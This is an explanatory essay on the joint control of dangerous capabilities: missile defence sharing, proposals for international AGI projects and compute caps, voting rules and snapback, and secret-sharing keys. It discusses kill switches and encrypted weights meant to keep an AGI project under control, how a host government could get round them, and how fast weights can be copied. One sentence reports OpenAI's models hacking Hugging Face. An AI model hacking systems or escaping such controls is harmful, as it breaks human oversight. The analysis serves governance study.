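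A company might own part of Golden Dome. Stone and Taylor reported in April 2025 that SpaceX had proposed a subscription, with the government paying for access to the technology instead of owning it. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "This is not true." The reported plan involved from 400 to more than 1,000 tracking satellites, and SpaceX would have left the weapons to others, according to Fortune (2025). CSIS's *The Golden Dome as a Service* argues for commercial ownership on the ground that companies update their technology faster than the government can.

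Under a subscription, a company would control the satellites that supply the interceptors' targeting data. The company could threaten to withhold the data, much as France withheld uranium from Iran, its partner in the Eurodif enrichment company. But Washington has legal power over an American company, whereas Iran had none over France.

### What allies share

The United States shares far more with its allies than it ever offered Moscow. Since 1958, Canadian and American officers have watched for attacks together in NORAD, the two countries' joint command. But Canada declined to join American missile defence in 2005 and has no say over when the interceptors fire. Trump said in May 2025 that joining Golden Dome would cost Canada $61 billion, or nothing if it became an American state.

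Japan helped develop the SM-3 Block IIA and has its own interceptors, which it can fire without American permission. NATO has come closest to sharing the decision to fire. In 2016 it took command of an American interceptor site in Romania, under firing rules the allies had approved beforehand. American sailors still operate the site, so the United States could tell them to stop taking NATO's orders.

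Territory matters even between allies. Trump said in January 2026 that the United States needed Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, for Golden Dome. The American military already runs a warning radar there with Danish consent.

### The Russian and Chinese response

Russia and China called the project "deeply destabilizing" in May 2025. The *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), published by the Chinese Foreign Ministry, accused some nuclear powers of planning a first strike and then using defences "to repel a radically weakened retaliatory strike". This is the calculation in the example of A and B, though being able to launch such an attack does not prove that a state intends to.

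A year later, China and Russia called Golden Dome "a clear threat to strategic stability" (Wang, *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*). According to OSW (2026), China also backed Russia's proposal to keep the limits on long-range weapons in the New START treaty, which had expired in February 2026. Those limits would not have covered missile defences.

Neither government has publicly asked for a share in Golden Dome, and Washington has not publicly offered one. Even exchanging warnings remains contentious. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called for advance notice of ballistic missile launches, the kind of information the Moscow centre would have stored. China dismissed the call as political theatre, and Russia asked for a detailed explanation, according to RuNews24's *«Политический спектакль»* (2026).

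On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they announced no specific steps. They have yet to say whether the talks will cover launch warnings or missile defence.

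## Proposals for joint control of advanced AI

Some researchers think future AI systems could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and have gone back to the plans of 1946 for ideas about controlling them. An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to users. Developers set the weights by training, in which thousands of specialised chips process vast amounts of data and gradually adjust the numbers. Most proposals for joint control are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, and superintelligence, which would far surpass human abilities.

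### How writers on AI use the 1946 plans

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some use that history as a model to follow, some borrow concepts such as deterrence, and some look for mistakes to avoid. Others cite the Acheson–Lilienthal Report to show that governments once took radical ideas seriously.

Writers on AI governance disagree about the lessons of the 1946 plans. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. Moscow saw it as an attempt to make the American nuclear lead permanent, and the group expects rivals to reject any AI plan that does the same. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, revive the idea of international control but concede that it has no modern precedent and would require states to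 give up much of their sovereignty. Guerreschi leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which is trying to win over about a dozen people who might persuade President Trump to pursue a treaty with China.

*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, concludes from the Baruch Plan's failure that countries resist giving up sovereignty, but calls such concessions in arms control largely symbolic. That description does not fit the Baruch Plan, under which foreign staff would have run a country's uranium mines.

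### Inspectors, a joint laboratory or a monopoly

"International control" can mean several different things. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, distinguish bodies by what they would do:

- An inspecting agency would set standards for national and private projects and might check that they complied, much as the IAEA does for nuclear energy.
- A joint laboratory would bring researchers together to work on safety, while companies and governments went on building their own models.
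- A joint developer would build or acquire advanced AI and give its members access. Ho and colleagues compare it to the IAEA's fuel bank and the Atomic Development Authority.

The comparison with the Authority holds only if the joint developer has a monopoly, but the developer that Ho and colleagues describe could have competitors.

An inspection agency would not change who owns advanced AI. The IAEA can report violations but cannot punish them, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out. Enforcement therefore falls to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. The paper also notes that the United States rejected a scheme for verifying the ban on biological weapons because it feared exposing companies' secrets. AI companies would have even more to fear, since an inspector with access to a model's weights could steal the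 whole product. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore concentrates on chips. It includes a full treaty text, a plan for introducing it in stages, and ways to find existing AI chips and monitor them.

A joint laboratory would be easier to set up because it would not restrict anyone. Its researchers would need access to the best private models, which companies might refuse to give, and it could draw safety specialists away from the companies that most need them.

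Governments could also combine these designs. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, proposes national regulation, an inspection agency, a non-proliferation treaty, and a partnership among the United States, its allies and private companies to develop AI.

### Two detailed proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a treaty that would limit the computing used to train AI. States would ban systems trained with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and regulate those trained with more than 10²¹. By outside estimates, OpenAI had already used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, so governments would have had to withdraw a product that millions of people were using. An international agency would study powerful systems, much as the Authority's laboratory was to study atomic explosives, and could lift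 the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build them safely.

The fullest plan for a monopoly is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research group Forethought. Its model is Intelsat, the organisation through which many countries jointly owned communications satellites from 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* attributes Intelsat's origins to American hopes of winning prestige in the space race and preventing a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T.

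| | Miotti, 2023 | Forethought, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state | Nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany; others may buy in |
| Large training runs by others | Banned above 10²⁴ operations | Above 10²⁷ operations, only with the project's approval |
| Computers | States report large concentrations of chips | The project's data centres are half in the United States and half in other founding countries |
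| Models | The agency studies powerful systems | The project owns its models and divides the encrypted weights among the founders |
| Voting | Left to later negotiations | By investment, with 52 per cent for the United States |
| Enforcement | National laws, and reports to the UN Security Council | Violators lose access to AI products and AI-related trade |

Under Forethought's plan, the other eight founders would share 15 per cent of the equity. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that respected the training limit and did not attack members. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to governments, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

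Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Any four of the smaller founders could therefore block a major decision.

The founders' condition matters because without it the United States could end up taking even major decisions alone. If companies bought all the shares on sale, only 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes, and the American 52 per cent would amount to 67.5 per cent of those votes, just over two-thirds. The draft treaty at the end of the note omits the condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes.

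Forethought also worries that the United States might seize the data centres once the project had created AGI. It proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches and, "if technically feasible", encrypting the weights so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. But American engineers could disconnect the switches in data centres on American soil. The project would also have to decrypt the weights to run the model, at least inside the chips, so whoever controlled the building might be able to copy them.

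### Uranium and chips

Chips are the closest thing in AI to uranium, because developers need huge numbers of them to train the most advanced models and only a few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their circuits. Governments could supervise this supply chain more easily than they could have searched the world for ore in 1946.

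Chips are harder to find once they have been sold. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing hardware, concede that chips are difficult to detect because they are not radioactive.

Chips also have far more civilian uses than uranium had in 1946. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants proposed treating every national uranium mine as a violation, so that inspectors would not have to judge its purpose. Governments could hardly treat every national data centre this way, because banks, hospitals and shops depend on them. An inspector would have to work out what a centre's chips were computing, and whether several smaller sites were sharing one training run. Forethought's draft would also require judgements about purpose, because a member that trained a model above the limit would have to show that it was not giving the model the ability to automate AI research.

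A limit on training would also go out of date. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in four years, and many more groups could afford it. Miotti expects this and proposes that governments review the limit at least once a year. But each time governments lowered it, they would outlaw work that had been legal, and companies would lobby against the change.

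### Strategic balance when the asset can be copied

An enrichment plant stays where its owners built it, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in about four and a half hours. The owner still has the original and may not know a copy exists. Abdul Qadeer Khan needed years to build a plant after he stole Urenco's centrifuge designs, whereas someone who stole weights would need only enough computers to run them.

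This changes the effect of strategic balance, the policy of spreading plants among countries to discourage seizure. In the earlier example, country A had a bomb 12 months after seizing its plant, one month before its neighbours. Suppose instead that each country has a data centre with a full copy of a powerful model, and that A seizes its site and removes the project's restrictions within a day. If the others again take a month to respond, A still leads by about a month. But under the 1946 plan they would have had most of a year to stop A before it had a weapon, whereas A could use the model before their ministers had met.

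A month's head start might also be worth more. Forethought considers a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves so quickly that training becomes 100,000 times more efficient in a year, or about 2.6 times more efficient each month. If A alone kept improving the model during the month's delay, it would get 2.6 times as much from each chip as its neighbours. After a six-month delay, it would get more than 300 times as much.

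Giving every country a full copy of the model would also give thieves more places to steal it from. Forethought's proposal to divide the weights reduces that risk and creates a different kind of balance between the members. If the United States left without copying the model, the other eight founders could still reassemble it. If the United States copied the model first, each side would have the model and about half of the project's computers.

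The balance would then depend on the chips, which are much harder to copy than model weights. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could refuse to supply equipment for making new ones. That sanction would work slowly because existing chips would keep running for years. It would fail if one important supplier sided with the United States. Strategic balance therefore still makes some sense for computers, but spreading copies of the weights would not restore the warning time that the 1946 plan relied on.

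### Private companies and hidden capabilities

In 1946 the American government owned the main atomic plants, so Truman could offer to transfer them if Congress agreed. Private companies now own most advanced AI. Chesterman notes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022. Under Forethought's proposal, one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would do the work under contract. This would avoid a forced purchase, but much of the practical knowledge would stay with employees of American companies, who would be subject to American law.

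Nuclear weapons were also easier to recognise. Hiroshima showed everyone what the bomb could do, and American aircraft detected fallout from the first Soviet test within days. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could study the same model and disagree about whether it was dangerous.

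Dangerous abilities can also appear in small systems, which a monopoly on the largest training runs would not cover. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how researchers at a small drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, used AI to search for toxic molecules and had 40,000 candidates within a few hours. Some were known poisons such as the nerve agent VX, and the software predicted that many others would be far more toxic.

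### The dispute over a monopoly

The main argument for a monopoly is that it could end a race in which each developer cuts corners for fear of falling behind. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in such a race between the United States and China: the other side might win, the rivalry might lead to war, or people might lose control of the AI. A project without close competitors could stop when it found a problem, and Forethought thinks even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable.

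This works only if the likely competitors join or accept the limit. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it assumes the United States would refuse to include it, and admits that this could lead to racing or conflict. It also wants the project to begin with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise occur, to get well ahead. China would see its main rival's allies pooling their money to build superintelligence faster. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem committed to such a race, so the project could help start the race it was meant to prevent.

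A monopoly could also share the profits of AI with countries that have no AI industry. Forethought's proposal would give 52 per cent of the profits to the United States and 10 per cent to countries in good standing, with half of that 10 per cent split equally and half by population. If 180 countries qualified, one with 1 per cent of their combined population would receive about 0.08 per cent of the profits. That is more than most countries can expect from private companies, and it might still be a large sum if AI transformed the world economy.

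Critics fear that whoever controlled the only advanced AI would have enormous power over everyone else. Forethought replies that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single government, because each member would insist on protection against the others. This is a good argument for preferring a joint project to a purely American one. It is less persuasive against regulated competition between companies, in which no single body has so much power. Forethought also lists the concentration of power among its main doubts.

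A monopoly could also keep useful tools from people who need them for defence. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models stopped his team from using them to respond. The team used an openly available Chinese model instead.

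A single project would be an obvious target for spies and ambitious insiders. Supporters can answer that a few sites could be guarded better than many companies' offices. But each additional member country would give more people access, which is how the Urenco partnership lost its designs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends detailed plans against the theft of weights and internal power grabs, and auditors independent of the managers. These precautions would help against a rogue director, but much less against a host government that sent in its army.

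The hardest objection to answer is the one Boudreaux and colleagues draw from 1946, that rivals will reject a plan that locks in the leader's advantage. Forethought acknowledges that its plan would let the United States entrench its dominance, and thinks Washington would not join otherwise. The plan would invite China to buy shares, and the treaty would be an interim arrangement, to be replaced by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever came first. Intelsat is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because the United States began with about 61 per cent of it and later lost its majority.

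The founders would have 67 per cent of the votes even if countries bought every share on sale. China could buy all 23 per cent and still be unable to block a decision the founders agreed on. The later negotiations could also begin after the project had built AGI, when the United States would have the strongest position and the least reason to give it up. A Chinese leader would have much the same reason to refuse as Stalin had in 1946.

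Forethought's plan is therefore more likely to give America's allies some influence over American AI than to end the rivalry with China. Ending that rivalry would take either a project that China could help govern or limits that both governments could verify without a joint project.

### Where governments stand

In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating the technology. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

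Trump told the UN General Assembly that same week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the Security Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then add ways to verify them and a global alert system. He and Sam Altman of OpenAI had announced that month that they were slowing AI development at their companies, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

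Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington later that week to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting serious incidents. In their statements, they also adopted Trump's term "super intelligence" for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Like the missile-warning centre that Washington and Moscow planned in 2000, the channel would carry information and leave each government in full control of its own systems.

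Three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the meeting that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump told NBC that they also favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation.

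The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They have announced nothing that would give an international body ownership of any chips or models, or the right to inspect them.

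## Decision rules compared: veto, majority and automatic triggers

Countries that jointly own a missile fleet, an enrichment plant or an AI model need a rule for deciding when to use it. American officials at first wanted NATO's missile fleet to fire only if every member agreed, whereas Baruch wanted to prevent any country from vetoing the punishment of a violator. Governments can also agree on an automatic trigger, so that a defined event sets off the response without another vote.

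Every decision rule allows two kinds of mistake. In a wrongful use, the members use the capability when they should not, for example by firing missiles because of a false warning. In a missed use, they fail to act when they should, for example because one member is protecting an ally that has seized a plant. Most changes to a rule that make one mistake rarer make the other more common.

### Five countries with one vote each

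Suppose five countries jointly own a weapon and each independently judges every proposal to use it. Each approves a justified use with probability 0.9 and an unjustified one with probability 0.1.

If all five countries must agree, and each judges correctly 90 per cent of the time, they approve a justified use with a probability of only 59 per cent (0.9⁵). They approve an unjustified use with a probability of one in 100,000 (0.1⁵).

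If three votes are enough, the weapon is available when three, four or all five countries approve. For a justified use, the probability is 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵, or 99.1 per cent. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.86 per cent for an unjustified use.

| Votes needed | Justified uses approved | Unjustified uses approved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.001% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.046% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.86% |
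| 2 | 99.95% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 99.999% | 41.0% |

The best row depends on how the harm of a wrongful use compares with the harm of missing a justified one. If justified and unjustified proposals are equally common, lowering the requirement from five votes to four allows 729 more justified uses for each additional unjustified one, so unanimity is better only if a wrongful use is more than 729 times as harmful as a missed one. Lowering the requirement from four votes to three allows only nine more justified uses for each additional unjustified one, so requiring four votes is better than requiring three if a wrongful use is more than nine times as harmful.

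Unjustified proposals may be much more common than justified ones, since warning systems produce false alarms and governments exaggerate threats. If there are 50 unjustified proposals for each justified one, requiring unanimity is better than requiring four votes once a wrongful use is about 15 times as harmful as failing to approve a justified one. A mistaken nuclear strike could easily be that harmful, but a pointless inspection, which wastes a few days, would not be.

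Many real rules give one country a veto. If the three votes must include country A's, the five approve 89.7 per cent of justified uses and 0.52 per cent of unjustified ones. Requiring any four votes would approve more of the justified uses and fewer of the unjustified ones, so A's veto does not make decisions more accurate when all five are equally good judges. A better argument for the veto is that A may have the most to lose, as the United States would have had if its allies had fired NATO's missiles.

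### When countries vote in blocs

These figures assume that the countries judge independently, so that one country's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Alliances break this assumption. If B and C always copy A, the five countries make only three separate judgements.

| Votes needed | Justified uses, separate votes | Justified uses, with the bloc | Unjustified uses, separate votes | Unjustified uses, with the bloc |
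|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.0% | 72.9% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 89.1% | 0.046% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 90.0% | 0.86% | 10.0% |

When three votes are enough, A now decides alone, and the chance of approving an unjustified use rises almost twelvefold. Under a unanimity rule, D and E can still block a use that A wrongly approves, although an unjustified use is 100 times as likely to be approved as before.

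A bloc can also form to protect an ally. If D and E refuse to punish the ally whatever it does, the five can never punish it under a rule that requires four or five votes. Under a rule that requires three, they can punish it only if A, B and C all agree, which happens in 72.9 per cent of justified cases if those three judge independently.

Countries with no loyalty to one another can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence. Suppose one unjustified proposal in 100 comes with a satellite image so misleading that it convinces every country. Even under a unanimity rule, at least 1 per cent of unjustified proposals would then pass, about 1,000 times the figure in the first table. Images from a second satellite might reduce these errors, but adding a sixth country that looks at the same image would not.

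### The cost of reaching agreement

A voting rule also affects how long members argue before they decide. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock included this in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, which asks what rule a person would choose before knowing which side he would be on in later votes. They weighed two costs:

- **External costs** are what a member expects to lose when others outvote it. These fall as the rule requires more votes, and disappear under unanimity because every member can block a decision it dislikes.
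- **Decision costs** are the time and effort of getting agreement. These rise with the number of votes required, and rise steeply near unanimity, when any member can hold out for a reward.

The best rule is the one with the lowest total. The invented figures below show how this works for five countries. In the last two columns, a crisis triples the figure for bargaining because each day of delay does more harm.

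| Votes needed | Cost when others outvote a member | Cost of agreement | Total | Cost of agreement in a crisis | Total in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 3 | 43 |
| 2 | 25 | 2 | 27 | 6 | 31 |
| 3 | 12 | 5 | 17 | 15 | 27 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | **15** | 30 | 35 |
| 5 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 90 |

Four votes are best in normal times and three in a crisis. Buchanan and Tullock concluded more generally that a simple majority is not inherently the right rule. A group should require more votes for decisions that could badly hurt the losing side and fewer for routine ones.

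Their scheme fits joint control less well in treating unanimity as free of external costs, because a country can suffer when the group does nothing. If A seizes a plant and vetoes any response, B has not been outvoted, but its neighbor is now building a bomb. Suppose the risk of failing to act when needed adds 1 to the total for three votes and 8 to the total for four. Three votes would then be best even in normal times, with a total of 18 against 23 for four.

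### Automatic triggers and false alarms

With an automatic trigger, members agree on their response in advance, so they don't have to bargain during a crisis. It may also deter better than a vote, since a violator can't escape it by winning over or frightening a few voters. But members must then respond to false alarms too.

Imagine a system that monitors one country for a violation, which has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year. If there is a violation, the system detects it with a probability of 95 per cent. In a year without one, it has a 2 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. In 10,000 such years:

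- there are 100 violations, of which the system detects 95 and misses 5;
- there are 9,900 years without a violation, and the system raises a false alarm in 198 of them.

Only 95 of the 293 alarms, about a third, are real, although the system looks very accurate. False alarms outnumber real ones because violations are rare. If the treaty covers 20 countries, its members can expect a false alarm about every two and a half years and a real one about every five.

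An automatic response to these alarms does more good than harm only if the benefit of responding to a real violation is more than about twice the damage of responding to a false alarm. Suspending deliveries of reactor fuel might meet that condition, because the members can resume them after a mistake. Bombing a plant would be much harder to justify.

Better evidence helps a great deal. If a response requires alarms from two independent systems, each as accurate as the original one, the members respond to about 90 real violations and 4 false ones over 10,000 years. About 96 per cent of their responses are justified, but the members miss 10 violations instead of 5. This works only if the two systems make unrelated mistakes. Two radars tracking the same research rocket might both misidentify it as a missile.

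Other members must also be able to check the triggering event. Soldiers at the gates of a jointly owned plant would be a reasonable trigger, since the staff would see them. The French plan of 1932 relied on a poor trigger, a government's own report of an attack.

### Inspections that go ahead unless members object

Governments can combine the speed of a trigger with some of the protection of a vote by letting action go ahead automatically unless enough members vote to stop it. In a body of five countries, requiring four objections to stop a measure has the same effect as requiring two approvals to start it, provided every country votes yes or no. The results can differ when countries abstain or cannot decide in time. With one approval, one objection and three abstentions, the measure fails under the approval rule but goes ahead under the objection rule.

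The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses a reversed burden for challenge inspections, in which one member state accuses another of breaking the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, the procedure is as follows:

1. The accuser sends a request to the treaty's Executive Council, which has 41 members, and to the head of its inspectorate. The request can name any place on the accused state's territory.
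2. The head of the inspectorate checks that the request is complete and passes it to the accused state at least 12 hours before inspectors arrive at the border.
3. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. Three quarters of all its members must find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.
4. The inspectors investigate and report. The accused state must let them establish the relevant facts but may protect unrelated secrets.
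5. The Council reviews the report. If it finds that the accuser abused the procedure, it considers making that state pay some of the cost.

Blocking an inspection takes three quarters of the Council's 41 members, or 31 when rounded up. If the accuser and the accused both have seats, 31 of the other 39 members would have to object, so any nine could keep the inspection going by voting against the objection, abstaining or missing the meeting. This makes it hard for an accused state to escape inspection, but it also lets an accuser with nine reliable allies push through an abusive request. The rule evidently reflects a judgment that an unnecessary inspection is much less harmful than a missed violation, and the inspected state's right to protect unrelated secrets further limits the harm an unnecessary inspection can do.

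No government seems to have used the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection procedure since the treaty took effect in 1997. The legal analysis *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) described it as "uncharted territory". Member states have asked the treaty's inspectorate, the OPCW, to improve its readiness for such an inspection (OPCW, 2025). Accusers probably hesitate because they might have to reveal intelligence, and because a clean report would embarrass them and strengthen the accused. Reversing the burden means the accuser doesn't have to win a vote, but some government still has to make the accusation.

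### How snapback works

The UN Security Council reversed the burden for sanctions in resolution 2231 of July 2015. The resolution endorsed an agreement in which Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Under the normal rule, any permanent member could have vetoed new sanctions if Iran broke the agreement. The negotiators therefore arranged for the Council to vote on keeping the old sanctions lifted. The text, reproduced by the United Nations, created a procedure that became known as snapback:

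1. Any state taking part in the agreement could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance" by another.
2. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the relief. If no member had proposed one within 10 days, the Council's president had to do so.
3. If the Council did not adopt that resolution, six earlier sanctions resolutions would return automatically at the end of the 30 days. The complaining state could stop the process by reporting that the parties had resolved the problem.

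Like most Security Council resolutions, a resolution to continue Iran's sanctions relief needed nine votes and no veto. Any one of Britain, France and the United States could therefore restore the sanctions by making a complaint and then vetoing the resolution. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

The same resolution also contained a default that favoured Iran. When a commission of the agreement's participants recommended approving certain nuclear sales to Iran, the sales counted as approved unless the Council rejected them within five working days.

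Snapback made a missed response unlikely but gave less protection against a wrongful one, because a complaining state didn't have to prove its case to a court or win a majority. The United States tried to use it in August 2020, two years after leaving the agreement. According to *Iran* (2025), by the monitoring organisation Security Council Report, most other members dismissed the attempt because the United States was no longer a participant. They avoided an unwanted return of sanctions by disputing who was entitled to start the process, and Russia and China used a similar argument five years later.

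### The votes of September 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom restarted the process with their *Letter dated 28 August 2025* (2025), which notified the Council that Iran was breaking its commitments. According to Security Council Report, the three governments cited a stock of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. They had offered to extend the resolution if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its most highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They also wanted to finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October. The resolution was originally due to expire on 18 October.

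South Korea, which held the Security Council presidency in September, submitted the resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran. The Council voted on 19 September. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* lists Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia in favour. Nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The resolution got four of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it.

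A week later the Council voted on a proposal from Russia and China, circulated in August, to extend the 2015 resolution by six months to allow more time for talks. Every member voted as it had on 19 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

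The reversed burden decided the outcome. Under the normal rule, the same nine members would have had just enough votes to impose new sanctions, but a Russian or Chinese veto would have stopped them.

### Russia and China reject the result

In *Explanation of Vote by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia following the UNSC Vote*, Russia's ambassador said Moscow would "not recognize the validity" of any step in the process. He argued that the three European governments had lost the right to use the process because they had broken the agreement, by failing to deliver the promised economic benefits and by keeping their own sanctions. Russia also complained that they had not completed the agreement's dispute procedure, which allowed up to 35 days for talks before anyone went to the Security Council.

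The wording of resolution 2231 supports the Europeans' right to complain, since it requires only a notification by a participant that believes there has been a serious breach. The objection about the dispute procedure is stronger, because the agreement placed that procedure before a notification, and the Europeans had begun it in January 2020 but then suspended it. However, the resolution only encouraged participants to use the procedure and did not make it a condition for the Council's vote. The Council had no court to settle the argument, so each side acted on its own reading.

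Russia and China maintain that the resolution expired on 18 October 2025, ending all UN sanctions. They could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they could obstruct the bodies meant to supervise them. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says they rejected candidates for a panel of experts that would have investigated violations and opposed an American request to update the sanctions list. The dispute also prevented the Council from choosing leaders for its other committees. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the deadlock had lasted a record eight months by August.

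Two Council votes in 2026 show how much the decision rule mattered. In March Russia challenged the agenda for a meeting on the sanctions. Eleven members supported the agenda, Russia and China opposed it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The question was procedural, so no member could veto it, and the meeting went ahead. On 17 September the members divided the same way over a resolution to extend the panel's mandate for a year. The veto applied to this vote, and Russia and China used it to end the mandate (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026).

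| Date | Question | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Continue sanctions relief | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed, so sanctions returned |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend resolution 2231 by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed |
| 12 March 2026 | Adopt the agenda | 11 | 2 | 2 | Passed; no veto applied |
| 17 September 2026 | Extend the expert panel | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |

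The repeated line-ups also look much more like bloc voting than like 15 independent judgements.

The panel had never started work because the Council had to approve its members by consensus, Nichols (2026) explains in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. The sanctions returned unless the Council voted to stop them, whereas the panel needed consensus to start and a Council vote to continue. The committee that oversees the sanctions survives because it has no fixed term, The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* reports, though it still lacks a chair.

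The 2015 negotiators could have reduced this problem by letting the UN secretary-general appoint the experts and keeping the panel in place as long as the sanctions lasted. But sanctions work only if governments stop the banned trade in their own ports and banks. The Associated Press reports that France is studying other ways to enforce the sanctions. One possibility is a monitoring team outside the Council, like the one that replaced the UN's experts on North Korea after a Russian veto in 2024. Such a team could publish evidence but could not make Russia or China act on it.

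### Dividing a key

Technology can enforce a voting rule if the members need a key to use the capability. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the computer scientist Adi Shamir introduced a way to divide such a key into pieces and set how many are needed to recover it. Anyone with fewer pieces learns nothing about the key.

In a small example, three countries share a lock that opens with the number 5, and any two of them should be able to open it. An official chooses the line 5 + 3x, whose value at x = 0 is the secret. The calculations are modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The official gives each country one point on the line:

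- A gets (1, 8), because 5 + 3 × 1 = 8.
- B gets (2, 11), because 5 + 3 × 2 = 11.
- C gets (3, 14), because 5 + 3 × 3 = 14.

Two points determine a line. If A and B combine their points, they can see that the line rises from 8 to 11 in one step. Going back one step from A's point gives the secret, 8 − 3 = 5. A and C see a rise of 6 over two steps, which is also 3 per step, and recover the same secret. B and C can do the same.

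A alone cannot recover the secret. If the line rose by 8 per step, the secret would be 0. If it rose by 13, the secret would be 8 − 13 = −5, which is 12 modulo 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the official chose the slope at random, so A's point leaves all 17 equally likely. A could try every number in this small example, but real systems have far too many possible secrets to try.

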